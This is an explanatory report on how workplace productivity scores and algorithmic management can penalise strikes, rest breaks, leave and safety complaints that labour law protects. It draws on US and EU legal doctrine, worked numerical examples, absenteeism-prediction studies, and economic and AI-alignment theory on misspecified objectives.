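# How Productivity Scores Can Penalise Strikes, Breaks and Complaints That the Law Protects

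## Productivity scores at work and the conduct the law protects

Algorithmic management is the use of software, alone or alongside human managers, to assign, monitor or evaluate work or to discipline workers. It first drew attention on ride and delivery platforms, where an app does most of what a supervisor used to do. Employers in warehouses, call centres, banks and transport now use it too. It often includes a productivity score, which software computes from logged activity such as items handled per hour, idle minutes or shifts attended. Employers and platforms use the score to reward some workers and discipline others.

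Labour law forbids employers to penalise workers for certain acts, known as protected conduct, such as striking, organising, taking required breaks or leave, and reporting injuries or violations. Most of these acts involve stopping work or staying away from it. A score built only on output and presence drops by the same amount whether a worker stops to strike, use the toilet, attend a hospital appointment or idle. It is often unclear whether the resulting penalty breaks the law, because many of the relevant rules depend on why an employer acted, and the program that issued the penalty had no information about why the worker stopped.

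### From measurement to sanction

A productivity score starts with a device that logs events, such as a handheld scanner, a delivery app, a badge reader or a keystroke logger. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) gives other examples, including truck-cab cameras that track whether a driver is watching the road and call-centre software that follows the tone and content of each conversation.

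Software then condenses the log into a score, usually for a shift or a week. In a warehouse the typical score is the rate, the number of items a worker handles per hour. The rate is a productivity proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the value of someone's work. A careful packer who breaks nothing and trains newcomers may be worth more to the firm than a faster one, but the scanner records only the items handled. The score's designer must also choose which hours to count. Dividing items by the hours left after breaks and meetings gives a higher rate than dividing them by all the hours of the shift.

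A productivity score has no consequences until an employer compares it with a standard. Some employers set a fixed target. Others use a percentile threshold, a cut-off set by rank among co-workers, such as the slowest five percent. Under a percentile threshold, somebody always falls short, even if the whole group speeds up. Workers who fall short may be warned or dismissed, lose a bonus, or get fewer and worse shifts. *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, includes cancelling shifts based on performance scores among the practices surveyed, alongside automatic rewards and benchmarking workers against one another.

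In a hypothetical case, Dana picks orders in a warehouse at a steady 100 items an hour. During an eight-hour shift, Dana takes two ten-minute toilet breaks, spends twenty minutes reporting a broken ladder to the safety office, and picks 733 items. The software divides this by the full eight hours and records a rate of 92 items an hour. The target is 95, so the system drafts a warning and moves Dana down the queue for next week's shifts. A slower colleague, who picks 96 items an hour but works the whole shift without stopping, meets the target.

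A manager may be involved at any step in the chain, by setting the target, reading the ranking or signing the warning. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), found that most current applications assist managers rather than fully automate their decisions, but that the tools often increase the intensity of work despite this oversight. The chain doesn't need artificial intelligence, since one handwritten line of code can compare 92 with 95. A learned system, whose behaviour developers fit to data or to a reward, can do the same job using a formula that nobody wrote down.

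### How common such systems are

The highest figures come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports that 90% of managers in the United States worked for firms with at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The share averaged 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and was 40% in Japan. A firm counts if it has any one of fifteen kinds of tool, ranging from ordinary shift-scheduling software to tools that track work speed, display performance leaderboards or sanction poor performance. The OECD attributes the high totals to this broad definition.

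Its narrower figures are more relevant to scores that carry consequences. In the United States, 90% of firms had adopted tools for evaluating workers, compared with only 35% in the European countries and 11% in Japan. In every country, fewer firms used software to sanction poor performance than to reward good performance; across all the countries, the rates were 14% and 23%.

Surveys of workers give lower numbers. In Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), which draws on a 2024 survey, 19% of employees in the European Union reported that a computer program monitored their performance, 18% that it allocated their tasks and 10% that it set their hours. A separate Joint Research Centre survey from 2024 and 2025 found that 24% of workers had their schedules set automatically and 21% had their tasks allocated automatically. Other forms of algorithmic management were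 much rarer. In the United States, Equitable Growth reports that 37% of workers in a 2024 survey described regular productivity monitoring. In a larger survey in early 2025, about 42% of employees reported electronic monitoring of their performance, and fewer than a third of those reported "a lot" of it.

Part of the gap arises because a manager answers for a whole firm, where perhaps one department uses the tool, while a worker answers for a single job and may not know what software sets the roster. (In the 2025 American survey, 17% of employees were not sure whether anyone monitored them electronically.) A European Commission poll of small and medium-sized firms falls between the two. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) summarised it in October. Of the firms surveyed, 42% used AI or algorithmic management, and 36% of those users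 monitored performance with it, or about 15% of all the firms. Only 2% automated decisions fully.

None of these surveys counts penalties for protected conduct. The closest is a question in a 2022–2023 survey of about 4,000 California adults. *Exposure to Workplace Surveillance among California Workers*, by Mac, Yelin and colleagues, reports that 38% of those in work said their employer tracked how quickly they worked, and 24% feared losing their job if they worked too slowly or took any time for a break. The second figure combines pace with breaks, and it measures fear, which may not match what employers do. Fear still matters legally. Lawyers use the term "chilling effect" when workers give up a right because they expect a penalty for using it, even if no one is actually penalised.

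### Conduct that the law protects

Strikes and other joint action have the oldest protection. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, the main American statute on unions, gives employees the right to organise, to bargain collectively and to act together "for the purpose of collective bargaining or other mutual aid or protection". The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the Act, explains in *Your Rights* that this phrase covers strikes. Employees without a union also have the right to act together. The NLRB's *Concerted activity* gives examples that include talking with co-workers about pay, circulating a petition for better hours, and refusing together to work in unsafe conditions. Employers may not dismiss, discipline or threaten anyone for such acts.

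An employer need not pay strikers for the hours they miss and may permanently replace workers who strike over pay or conditions, though it may not dismiss them for striking. The law generally protects a walkout, but not a deliberate slowdown, in which employees stay at their posts and work at half speed. A worker who walked out and one who slowed down can therefore end the week with the same poor rate, even though the law generally protects only the walkout. In Europe, the right to strike rests mostly on national law, and its limits vary by country.

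The right to rest breaks varies even more by place. American federal law does not generally require meal or rest breaks for adults, but many states do. California, for example, requires ten paid minutes for every four hours of work. Federal safety rules separately require employers to provide toilets and let workers use them when they need to. In the European Union, the Working Time Directive gives workers a rest break whenever the working day exceeds six hours.

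The American Family and Medical Leave Act allows eligible employees up to twelve weeks of unpaid leave a year for illness and family care, after which they return to the same or an equivalent job. The Act does not cover people who have worked for the employer for less than a year or most people at firms with fewer than fifty employees. European countries grant sick leave under national law, with common minimum standards for maternity and parental leave.

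Several overlapping protections cover injury reports and complaints. The Occupational Safety and Health Act forbids American employers to retaliate against an employee who reports an injury or a hazard, even one who acts alone. If workers complain together, Section 7 applies too. The NLRB's *Protected Concerted Activity* describes a construction contractor that fired five employees after several of them appeared in a YouTube video about dangerous conditions; the case settled with full back pay. Section 8(a)(4) also protects employees who file charges with the Board or testify before it.

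Nearly all of these American rights belong to employees. Platforms commonly class their drivers and couriers as self-employed, and if that classification is correct, a courier who strikes has no claim under the National Labor Relations Act. Software often measures the least protected workers most closely. Mac and colleagues found that 59% of Californians in app-based work said someone tracked their speed, against 27% of those in traditional permanent jobs, and that twice as many feared losing their work over pace or breaks (34% against 17%). In Europe, three-quarters of the online platform workers surveyed for Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* reported constant time tracking. European discrimination law reaches somewhat further than American labour law, since the EU's Court of Justice has applied it to some self-employed people who do the work personally. Newer statutes on warehouse quotas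 and platform algorithms add further duties.

### Rules about motive and rules about effect

If a worker whom the law protects is penalised because of a low score, what the worker must prove depends on the kind of rule that applies.

Section 8(a)(3) of the National Labor Relations Act forbids employers to discourage union membership through discrimination in hiring, firing or working conditions. The employer must have acted *because* of the union activity, as the title of the NLRB's *Discriminating against employees because of their union activities or sympathies (Section 8(a)(3))* indicates. Workplace Fairness' *Retaliation for Union Activity/Collective Action* lists four elements of a retaliation claim: the worker took part in protected activity, the employer knew or believed so, the worker suffered an adverse action, and the protected activity motivated that action. The Board decides most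 such cases by a method named after its 1980 decision *Wright Line*. The Board's prosecutor must first show that the protected activity was a motivating factor, and the employer can then escape liability by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway. Suspicion does not satisfy the first step. *Wright Line*, from the law-firm blog Labor Relations Update, summarises one ruling as requiring sufficient evidence for an inference of hostility to unions.

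Section 8(a)(1) is broader and forbids employers to "interfere with, restrain, or coerce" employees in using their Section 7 rights. For many kinds of conduct, the test is whether it tends to have that effect. An older NLRB list of examples, *NLRA Violations*, includes violations that depend on this tendency, such as questioning employees about their union sympathies in circumstances that tend to interfere with their rights, and violations that depend on the employer's motive, such as punishing employees because they engaged in protected activity.

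This focus on effect also applies to facially neutral rules, which apply to everyone in the same words and do not mention protected conduct. In *Stericycle* (2023) the Board held that a work rule is presumptively unlawful if it has a reasonable tendency to discourage employees from using their rights, unless the employer shows a substantial business interest that a narrower rule could not serve. The Board had used more lenient tests before and has changed its position repeatedly. It also developed these tests largely for handbook policies on matters such as civility and confidentiality, so it is less certain how they apply to a numerical target.

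The distinction between motive and effect has exceptions under both sections. When an employer disciplines one person for joint action outside a union, the claim falls under Section 8(a)(1), but the Board usually still asks about motive. In *NLRB v. Great Dane Trailers* (1967), where a company had denied strikers their holiday pay, the Supreme Court held that some conduct is so destructive of employees' rights that it violates Section 8(a)(3) without proof of anti-union motive.

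European law distinguishes more clearly between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination is less favourable treatment on a protected ground, such as sex, ethnic origin, disability, age, or religion or belief. Indirect discrimination arises when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Intent is not required. In *Ruiz Conejero* (2018) the Court of Justice considered a Spanish law that let employers dismiss workers for repeated short absences, even for genuine illness. Disabled workers fall ill more often, so the Court held that the law could discriminate against them indirectly, and left the Spanish court to decide whether the aim of reducing absenteeism justified it. This route is weaker for strikers because the EU's list of protected grounds does not include union activity.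 They must rely on national law or persuade a court that commitment to a union counts as a belief. American civil-rights law has a similar doctrine, disparate impact, which covers race and sex among other characteristics, but not union activity.

Software makes the choice between these tests more important. Suppose Dana had reported the ladder on behalf of several co-workers, so that the report counted as joint action. Under a motive test, Dana's claim would be hard to prove, because the program held no record of the report and the manager who signed the warning may have seen only the number 92. Whoever chose the target or decided to count safety reports as idle time could still have had an unlawful motive, but Dana would need evidence of what that person intended. The employer can point out that the system warns everyone who scores below 95.

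The employer's argument that it would have done "the same thing anyway" is true only in the sense that any worker with a rate of 92 would have received the warning. Without the report, Dana would have had twenty more minutes to pick, which would have lifted the rate to almost 96 and avoided the warning. A court that looks only for a hostile state of mind never considers what would have happened without the report, because Dana's claim fails before the employer has to prove anything.

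In the OECD survey, the problem reported most often by managers who use the tools was unclear accountability when a decision turns out to be wrong, which 28% of them cited. The labour lawyers Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that the employer must remain responsible even when an outside vendor supplied the software. The employer would then be responsible for the warning, but under a motive test Dana would still have to show why the employer acted.

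Under a test of effect, nobody has to prove the employer's state of mind, and the logs used to produce the score can also serve as evidence if workers or regulators can get them. The employer can instead argue that measuring output is a legitimate aim, as it is for almost any business. The dispute is then about whether the firm could have measured output without counting Dana's twenty minutes in the safety office as idle time.

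## How a score that ignores reasons comes to penalise protected conduct

Dana fell short of the target because the software counted forty minutes in the toilet and the safety office as working time. This is the most direct way a score can penalise protected conduct, but there are three others. In a ranking, a worker who takes a break falls behind co-workers. A model fitted to old attendance records can treat strike days as a sign of unreliability. The chilling effect can also keep workers from using a right at all, so that no penalty appears in the records. All four can happen even if nobody wants fewer breaks or strikes.

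### Protected time counted as lost output

Let Y be the number of items a worker handles, T the time the software counts, and P the part of T that the worker spends on protected conduct. The recorded score is

Y / T

and a score that respects the right is

Y / (T − P).

Suppose the worker handles *a* items an hour while active and is active for all of the counted time T except P. Output is then a(T − P). The recorded score is a(1 − P/T), and the second score is *a*, the worker's speed. For Dana, *a* is 100, T is 480 minutes and P is 40 minutes, so the recorded score is 100 × (1 − 40/480), or about 92. With P removed, Dana scores 100, which is above the target of 95.

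Protected time lowers the score only if the employer leaves it in T, as with an unscheduled trip to the toilet, the walk to a distant break room or a conversation with a safety officer.

A whole day on strike or leave may not affect the rate, because the worker logs neither items nor hours. It lowers an attendance score instead, in the same way. A worker with twenty scheduled shifts who strikes on two of them and works the rest has a recorded attendance of 90%. If the score excluded the two strike days, attendance would be 100%.

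To subtract P, someone has to record the reason for each gap, but those records also give the employer a list of who complained and who went on strike.

### A cut-off that depends on co-workers

If the target is fixed at *c* items an hour, a worker can take up to T(1 − c/a) of protected time, P, before the score, a(1 − P/T), drops below the target. Under a percentile threshold, such as Amazon's five percent rule, *c* depends on other workers' scores, so the allowance does too.

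In a hypothetical warehouse, recorded rates follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 300 items an hour and a standard deviation of 15. The lowest 5% of rates are more than 1.645 standard deviations below the mean, so the cut-off is 300 − 1.645 × 15, or 275.3. One worker handles 285 items an hour while active, which is below average but higher than about 16% of the recorded rates. Over nine counted hours, this worker takes 24 minutes of protected breaks and handles 2,451 items in the remaining 8.6 hours. The software divides by all nine hours, which gives 272.3, and issues a warning. It would not have done so if it had divided by the 8.6 active hours, which gives 285.

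The co-workers also take breaks, about eleven minutes each. If they start skipping them, their recorded output rises by about 2%, since eleven minutes is roughly 2% of nine hours. The mean goes up to 306, the standard deviation to 15.3 and the cut-off to 280.8. A ten-minute break now gives the worker a score of 279.7, which is below the cut-off. The worker's allowance has shrunk from 18 minutes to just under 8, although the worker is no slower than before and the employer has not changed the rule.

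| Situation | Cut-off | Worker's breaks | Worker's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates as recorded | 275.3 | 24 minutes | 272.3 | Warning |
| Protected time removed for this worker only | 275.3 | 24 minutes | 285 | No warning |
| Protected time removed for everyone | about 281 | 24 minutes | 285 | No warning |
| Co-workers skip their breaks | 280.8 | 10 minutes | 279.7 | Warning |

The third row is the fairer correction, because it treats all the workers alike. If every co-worker had also taken 24 minutes, everyone's recorded score would have fallen by the same proportion and the ranking would have reflected speed alone. A worker at 285 would then have been in the bottom five percent with or without the correction. A percentile threshold therefore penalises workers for the protected time they take beyond what their co-workers take. Workers who need more of it may be pregnant, have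 a bladder condition or have a broken ladder to report.

Slower workers can also take less break time before a warning, even though they have the same right to breaks on paper. At the original cut-off, somebody who handles 300 items an hour could take 44 minutes of counted breaks, against 18 minutes for the worker at 285.

Skipping breaks helps a worker only while others keep taking theirs. Once everyone skips them, the ranking is back where it started and nobody has rested. This happens only if the employer recalculates the cut-off from recent rates. If the employer kept the cut-off at last year's figure, each worker's allowance would not depend on what the others did.

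### Models fitted to past absences

Absence is expensive to cover at short notice, and researchers have built models that forecast it for individual workers. *A time-series classification framework for individual-level absenteeism prediction under severe class imbalance* (Li, Roughan and Karunarathne, 2026) reduces each worker's history to a string of ones and zeros, one for each day present and zero for each day absent. Neural networks use a stretch of that string to predict attendance over the next five days. Stretches of 40 to 80 days gave the most balanced results. Li and colleagues intend the forecasts for direct use in scheduling systems.

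A strike day is a zero in such a string. The authors define absence more narrowly, as missing an allocated shift without telling the line manager beforehand, which would exclude booked leave and an announced strike. Their data do not follow this definition, because they took a public set of 740 records from 36 employees of a Brazilian courier company and counted every absence longer than zero hours as at least one absent day. The original records include a code for the reason, but the string of ones and zeros cannot record it.

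Li and colleagues had no strikes to study. Real attendance histories are not public, so they simulated most of a workforce of 1,000 and drew each simulated worker's attendance independently from day to day. An earlier absence in the simulation can show that a worker is often absent, but no simulated worker has an illness that recurs or a dispute that ends. Their balanced accuracy of about 80% (the average of the success rates on present and absent days) is therefore weak evidence of accuracy in a real workforce, and they present the work as a test of feasibility.

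With a window of 80 days, a striker's zeros would eventually drop out of the input. The pattern the model had learned from them would remain until somebody retrained it, and could affect people who never struck. Suppose the day and night workers at a depot each have 250 scheduled shifts a year. Everyone misses five shifts through illness, and the night workers miss another five by striking. The absence rate is 2% for day workers and 4% for night workers. A model that includes the type of shift among its inputs will forecast twice as much absence for a night worker, even one who joined after the strike ended. Any input that correlates with having joined the strike, such as shift, site or team, can have this effect, even if the model has no field for union activity.

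Hiring tools can use personal characteristics in the same way. *Integration of a machine learning model into a decision support tool* (Nath, Harfouche and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool fitted to the records of the same courier company. A manager enters an applicant's details, and the tool assigns the applicant to one of three classes, the worst being 16 to 120 hours of absence a month. In the paper's ranking of inputs, distance from home, age and body mass index each carried about 3% of the weight, while a single code for the reason for absence carried 31%. The best model classified 93% of the test records correctly, but it may be less accurate for new applicants. The 740 records came from only 36 employees, and someone's age, weight and distance from home come close to identifying them, so the model may have matched test records to employees whose other records were in the training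 data.

Union members can have more recorded absence than other workers even when nobody has been on strike. Goerke and Pannenberg (2012), in *Trade Union Membership and Sickness Absence*, found that German union members had more sickness absence than non-members and reacted more strongly to a cut in sick pay. *Unionization and sickness absence* (2010), which used British labour force data for 2006–2008, also found a substantial association between membership and sickness absence, and attributed it largely to the protection that unions give their members. If that explanation is right, a model fitted to sickness records will forecast more absence for workers who feel safe enough to stay at home when ill. Neither study examined a scoring system, so it is unknown how strongly such a model would pick up the association.

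### Rights that workers stop using

The chilling effect grows when workers do not know the cut-off. The worker at 285 who knows that the cut-off is 275.3 can take 18 minutes of breaks. A worker who knows only that it lies between 275 and 281 can safely take less than eight minutes, and so loses ten minutes of rest that the rule would have allowed. Such uncertainty is realistic. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), a study of warehouse workers under algorithmic management, reports that transparency was low and that workers looked outside their workplace for clues about how the algorithms worked.

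A worker deciding whether to use a right weighs its benefit against the likelihood and severity of a penalty. Nobody can put off going to the toilet for long. A complaint or petition is much easier to drop, because the whole group shares any improvement while the lost minutes count against one person. It would therefore probably take a smaller risk of being penalised over a score to deter collective conduct than to deter toilet breaks.

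There is little direct evidence. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* found little collective action among the workers it studied, in contrast to earlier research in which a small group had coordinated slowdowns. It suggests that the company's strict monitoring of union and strike activity may be one reason. That is plausible, but workers would also take little collective action if they saw no point in organising or expected to leave soon. More indirectly, the British study of union membership found some evidence that members were less likely than non-members to go to work while sick, as one would expect if people without protection feared the consequences of staying at home.

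Scores alone cannot reveal whether workers are giving up breaks, because a worwho does so has an ordinary score and no warning. Skipped breaks raise the recorded rate and, under a percentile threshold, also raise the cut-off for workers who still take theirs.

### Measures that become targets

The best-known general account of this kind of failure is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, Goodhart (1984) discussed the troubled results of a new approach to monetary policy that the British authorities adopted in 1971. Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997), in *'Improving ratings'*, a paper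 on audit in British universities.

Goodhart's law explains only part of the harm to protected conduct. Dana's score was misleading before anyone reacted to it. The law becomes relevant when workers start skipping breaks to raise their rate. A rise in the average from 300 to 306, which would probably have meant faster picking before, may then mean only that workers are resting less.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, lists four mechanisms behind the law, following a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant. All of them have counterparts in a warehouse:

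- **Regressional:** the measure and the goal correlate imperfectly. The worker with the highest rate is probably good, but probably also had light items that week.
- **Extremal:** pressure pushes behaviour outside the range where the correlation held. A high rate may go with good work at ordinary speeds and with injuries after nine hours without a pause.
- **Causal:** raising the measure does not raise the goal. Experienced packers are both fast and careful, but hurrying a newcomer does not supply experience.
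- **Adversarial:** people game the measure, for instance by taking the easy items first.

The amount of damage depends on the gap between the measure and the goal. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) treat the goal as the measure plus a discrepancy and study what happens as the measure is pushed ever higher. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the discrepancy takes extreme values. If its distribution has a long tail, pushing the measure further can become useless for the goal, which they call the weak form of Goodhart's law, or harmful to it, the strong form. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds that pushing the measure stays useful if extreme values are more common in the goal than in the discrepancy. These results concern very high values of the measure, so they apply more naturally to a bonus for the fastest workers than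 to a warning for the slowest.

Steven Kerr's *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (1975) collects cases in which organisations reward one kind of behaviour while hoping for another, such as universities that hope for good teaching but reward research. In one case close to this report's subject, an insurance company gave nearly all its claims staff a "merit" rise of 4 or 5%, with little regard to the quality of their work, but cancelled the rise for anyone with three or more absences or late arrivals in six months. The company hoped for performance but got the attendance it rewarded. Kerr blamed such mismatches partly on a fascination with objective criteria and a tendency to reward whatever is easiest to see.

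Kerr argued from cases and assumed that people find out which activities are rewarded and then do those, often neglecting everything else. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) objects that much of the later literature went further, treating measurement and reward as enough to produce the desired behaviour and ignoring the other ways firms influence their staff. Those other influences matter for protected conduct, because a worker who fears a hostile supervisor may keep skipping breaks even after the employer has corrected the score.

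Kerr's diagnosis fits safety reports better than it fits strikes. An employer that wants to hear about broken ladders but scores the time spent reporting them as idle is discouraging the behaviour it hopes for, which is the folly Kerr describes. Few employers hope for strikes, so a score that discourages them does not work against what most employers want. An employer that checked its rewards only against its own wishes might therefore find nothing to correct.

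### Tasks and attributes outside the measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer who can measure some of a worker's tasks but not others. The wage is αx + β, where x is measured output, α is the pay per unit and β is a fixed sum. Attention to one task makes it harder to attend to the others, so paying for the measured task draws effort away from the rest. The paper's example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

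In one version of the model, the job is worth nothing to the employer if the worker gives the unmeasured task no attention. The best contract is then a fixed wage with α at zero, even though the other task has a usable measure. This is because people are willing to do some work without extra pay, and on a fixed wage they will divide that work as the employer asks, but with any positive α they will put all of it into the measured task. Reporting hazards and training newcomers are unmeasured tasks of this kind.

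Toilet breaks and private phone calls are closer to what Holmstrom and Milgrom call personal business, activities in working hours that benefit only the worker. In their model, a worker continues such an activity until another minute of it is worth no more than α, the reward for a minute of measured work. Raising α therefore shortens breaks without any rule against them. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that an employer with good measures and strong incentives can allow more personal activities, because workers limit their own, while an employer with poor measures will rely on prohibitions. They were not writing about labour rights, but their argument implies that an employer can use a productivity score to discourage breaks it may not lawfully forbid, because workers lose some of their reward by taking them.

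In the model, an activity's social value and the likelihood of a ban also "need bear little relationship to each other". The employer allows an activity if the time workers would choose to spend on it is worth more than the same time spent on the employer's task. The employer may ban one activity and allow another that is worth less for any given amount of time, because workers would spend too long on the first.

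An employer could cite this theory to defend a score that counts breaks, but several of its assumptions fail in a scored workplace. Under the theory, if the measure is perfect and α equals the value of a minute's work, workers weigh each break against the value of the work lost, and the combined gain to employer and workers is as large as possible.

Pay in the model rises in a straight line with output. At 285 items an hour, a 24-minute break would cost a worker the piece-rate pay for 114 items. Under the cut-off in the earlier example, the first 18 minutes bring no penalty and the nineteenth brings a warning, so the penalty is not proportional to the output lost. The model also lets the employer compensate workers for lost freedom through the fixed sum β, but labour law generally does not let people sell their right to a safe workplace or to required breaks. Another assumption is that time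 spent on one activity always takes away from the others, which the paper lists as a caveat because it rules out activities that support one another. A rested picker may work faster, and a repaired ladder prevents lost days later. The model leaves out strikes, because its worker responds to a contract and cannot force the employer to change it.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applied this line of economics to artificial intelligence. It compares the designer of a reward function with the drafter of a contract, because neither can express everything that matters in terms that can be enforced or optimised. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, then asked what an optimiser does to the things its designer leaves out.

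Their model describes the state of the world by L attributes, all of which a person values. The person gives a machine an objective that includes only J of them, where J is smaller than L. The attributes share a limited resource, so once the limit is reached, one can rise only if another falls. Each attribute also has a floor below which it cannot go. The first theorem is that if the machine's optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the machine could reduce it slightly, use the freed resource to increase something the objective counts, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

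In a warehouse, picking items, taking breaks, making safety reports and doing union business all take time from the same nine-hour shift. If the score counts only the number of items picked, optimising it would end with nine hours of picking and nothing else, whichever algorithm was used. If the law requires the employer to schedule a break and someone enforces it, break time can't fall below the required amount, but complaints can still fall to zero because no one has to make one.

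A second theorem gives conditions under which the person's losses grow without limit. Roughly, any sufficiently large change in the world must be either impossible or bad, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. In the paper's example, a content-recommendation service values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but optimises only the first two. The total value rises at first and then falls. An employer could likewise see good results in the first months of a new score while the omitted attributes were already declining. The loss of break time is limited, because break time cannot go below zero, but a worker's health can keep getting worse after the breaks have gone.

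Both theorems also assume an optimiser that controls every attribute and continues until it can gain nothing more. A scoring program can affect how long workers spend in the toilet only through their response to the score, and they may ignore it, quit or complain to a regulator. A fixed target also stops putting pressure on workers once they meet it. A percentile threshold comes closer to what the theorems assume, because the cut-off rises as workers respond and the whole workforce can never meet it.

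The assumption that whoever sets the objective also values everything left out of it is harder to apply here. It holds for an employer that wants hazards reported and staff rested, and such an employer has its own reasons to fix the score. With strikes, the employer writes the formula, but the legislature is the one that values the omitted conduct. If workers stop striking because of the score, the employer will see no sign of a problem in its own results.

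## Three views of where the fault lies

Some writers on productivity scores treat the penalties for protected conduct as a measurement error that nobody wants and that a better score or an exemption would fix. Others see the scores as a means of control, and argue that employers use them to deter collective action or at least welcome that effect. Employers, with support from at least one court, reply that measuring work is lawful and useful, that exemptions and managers' judgement handle the hard cases, and that critics generalise from exceptions.

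### An error of measurement

Trade unions took the food-delivery platform Deliveroo to court in Bologna in 2019 and won a year later. They accused its algorithm of "blindness", which Deliveroo itself called "unconsciousness". A rider who missed a booked shift without cancelling it in time lost points, whether the reason was a strike, an illness or a child who needed care. Purificato (2021), in *Behind the scenes of Deliveroo’s algorithm*, describes the fault as a failure to distinguish riders who stayed away for trivial reasons from riders whose reasons the law recognises.

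Both words suggest missing information, and a score that contains no information about strikes cannot single out strikers. The breadth of the harm also suggests a mistake. An employer that wanted to punish strikers would gain little by also punishing riders with a fever, although it might want fewer absences of every kind. Some of the effects, such as the loss of safety reports, harm the employer too.

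If the fault is missing information, the remedy is for the employer to supply it and either subtract protected time from the count or exempt the worker from the penalty. This looks technically feasible, since a witness in the Bologna case said Deliveroo could already stop a rider's score from falling after certain accidents or a system malfunction.

Research on misspecified objectives supports the view that the fault lies in what the score omits, and it suggests two fixes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems assume an incomplete objective that never changes, but their paper also shows that the designer can do better if the objective refers to the full state of the world or if the designer can revise it over time. A warehouse score that referred to the full state would take account of why a worker had stopped. To revise a score over time, an employer could compare each month's warnings with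 leave records, safety reports and strike dates, and change the formula wherever they coincided. Both fixes assume that the employer wants to protect the conduct the score omits.

Calling the harm an error does not excuse an employer under rules based only on effect. Purificato also warns that programmers can build their preconceptions into code "intentionally or unintentionally", so a score may lack information because someone decided to leave it out. Purificato's remedies therefore go beyond a better formula to include a legal duty on platforms to be more open about their systems and a role for unions in consultation and bargaining over algorithms.

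### An instrument of control

Those who see scores as instruments of control start with why employers measure work. *Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) uses labour process theory to review research on algorithms from several disciplines. This tradition in sociology holds that managers need control over workers to get the most value from their labour, and that workers resist to keep their autonomy. Richard Edwards, whose 1979 book supplied the phrase "contested terrain", divided control into direction, evaluation and discipline. Kellogg and colleagues find that employers use algorithms to direct workers by restricting and recommending, evaluate them by recording and rating, and discipline them by replacing and rewarding. A warehouse rate with a cut-off involves at least four of these six mechanisms, since the scanner records, the software rates, and the result affects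 who keeps their job and who gets a bonus.

Control over pace can hinder collective action even if no rule mentions it. Assembly lines let employers set the speed of work by machine and made it harder for workers to move around and talk. Edwards wrote that the worker "became nearly as much locked in place as the machinery". A scanner that logs pauses has a similar effect, because a five-minute conversation about pay lowers the rate of everyone who stops to take part. Kellogg and colleagues add that algorithms can be more comprehensive, instantaneous, interactive and opaque than earlier technologies of control. Their argument concerns the value of labour and does not depend on employers being hostile to unions. An employer that wants more items per hour has a reason to want fewer conversations on any subject.

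Frerick, Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) make the stronger claim that employers deliberately use workplace technology against organising. In *Who's Got the Power?*, a July white paper from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the National Institute for Workers' Rights, they call this "algorithmic unionbusting" and define it as "using workplace technology to identify, coerce, or oust worker organizers". One part of their argument is that employers can save money by using data they already hold. American employers spend roughly $1.7 billion a year on consultants and law firms that specialise in avoiding unions, and one Iowa hospital spent at least $20,600 a day on consultants during a dispute. They also describe commercial software that combines productivity information with staff surveys, sales figures and other records to predict which sites, teams and individuals are more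 likely to organise.

In their account, ordinary productivity scores harm organising in two ways. Competitive metrics set workers against one another and so weaken the trust that organising needs. Monitoring records also make retaliation easy to justify, because an employer that wants to remove an organiser can search them for an infraction. This works best where many workers miss the target from time to time, because managers can choose which warnings to pursue even though the same formula applies to everyone. If the organiser sues, a genuine low score also supports the employer's defence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

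Frerick and colleagues take their classification of tactics from *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing* (2026), a study of union campaigns at Amazon, Starbucks and Boston University. Reiber, Kim and colleagues collected 142 documents for the study, including workers' accounts, press reports, leaked files and National Labor Relations Board records, and coded each instance in which technology helped an employer oppose a union. Four tactics appeared in all three campaigns.

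| Tactic | What employers use technology to do | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Track workers and infer their behaviour or traits, including whether a site may unionise | 33 |
| Spacing | Limit workers' chances to communicate, for example by isolating workstations or moving union supporters to other shops | 19 |
| Screaming | Overwhelm workers with anti-union messages through the apps and email they need for work | 24 |
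| Scabbing | Replace union labour, for example by hiring substitutes through an app or rerouting orders away from a strike | 19 |

None of the four is a productivity score, but scores can contribute to at least two of them. Reiber and colleagues understand organising as building relationships, which takes many one-to-one conversations. A score that counts conversation as idle time discourages each of them, much as spacing does. An employer whose surveillance reveals organising may also retaliate by giving the workers involved harder and harder tasks, either to make them leave or to create grounds for dismissing them. If the employer also scores those workers on speed, the harder tasks lower their scores, which the employer can then use to justify dismissing them.

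In one of their surveillance examples, Amazon treated signs of protected complaints as signs that workers might organise. According to leaked documents, it ranked stores of its Whole Foods grocery chain by their risk of unionising, using a "heatmap" whose inputs included staff turnover, calls to human resources and recorded safety violations.

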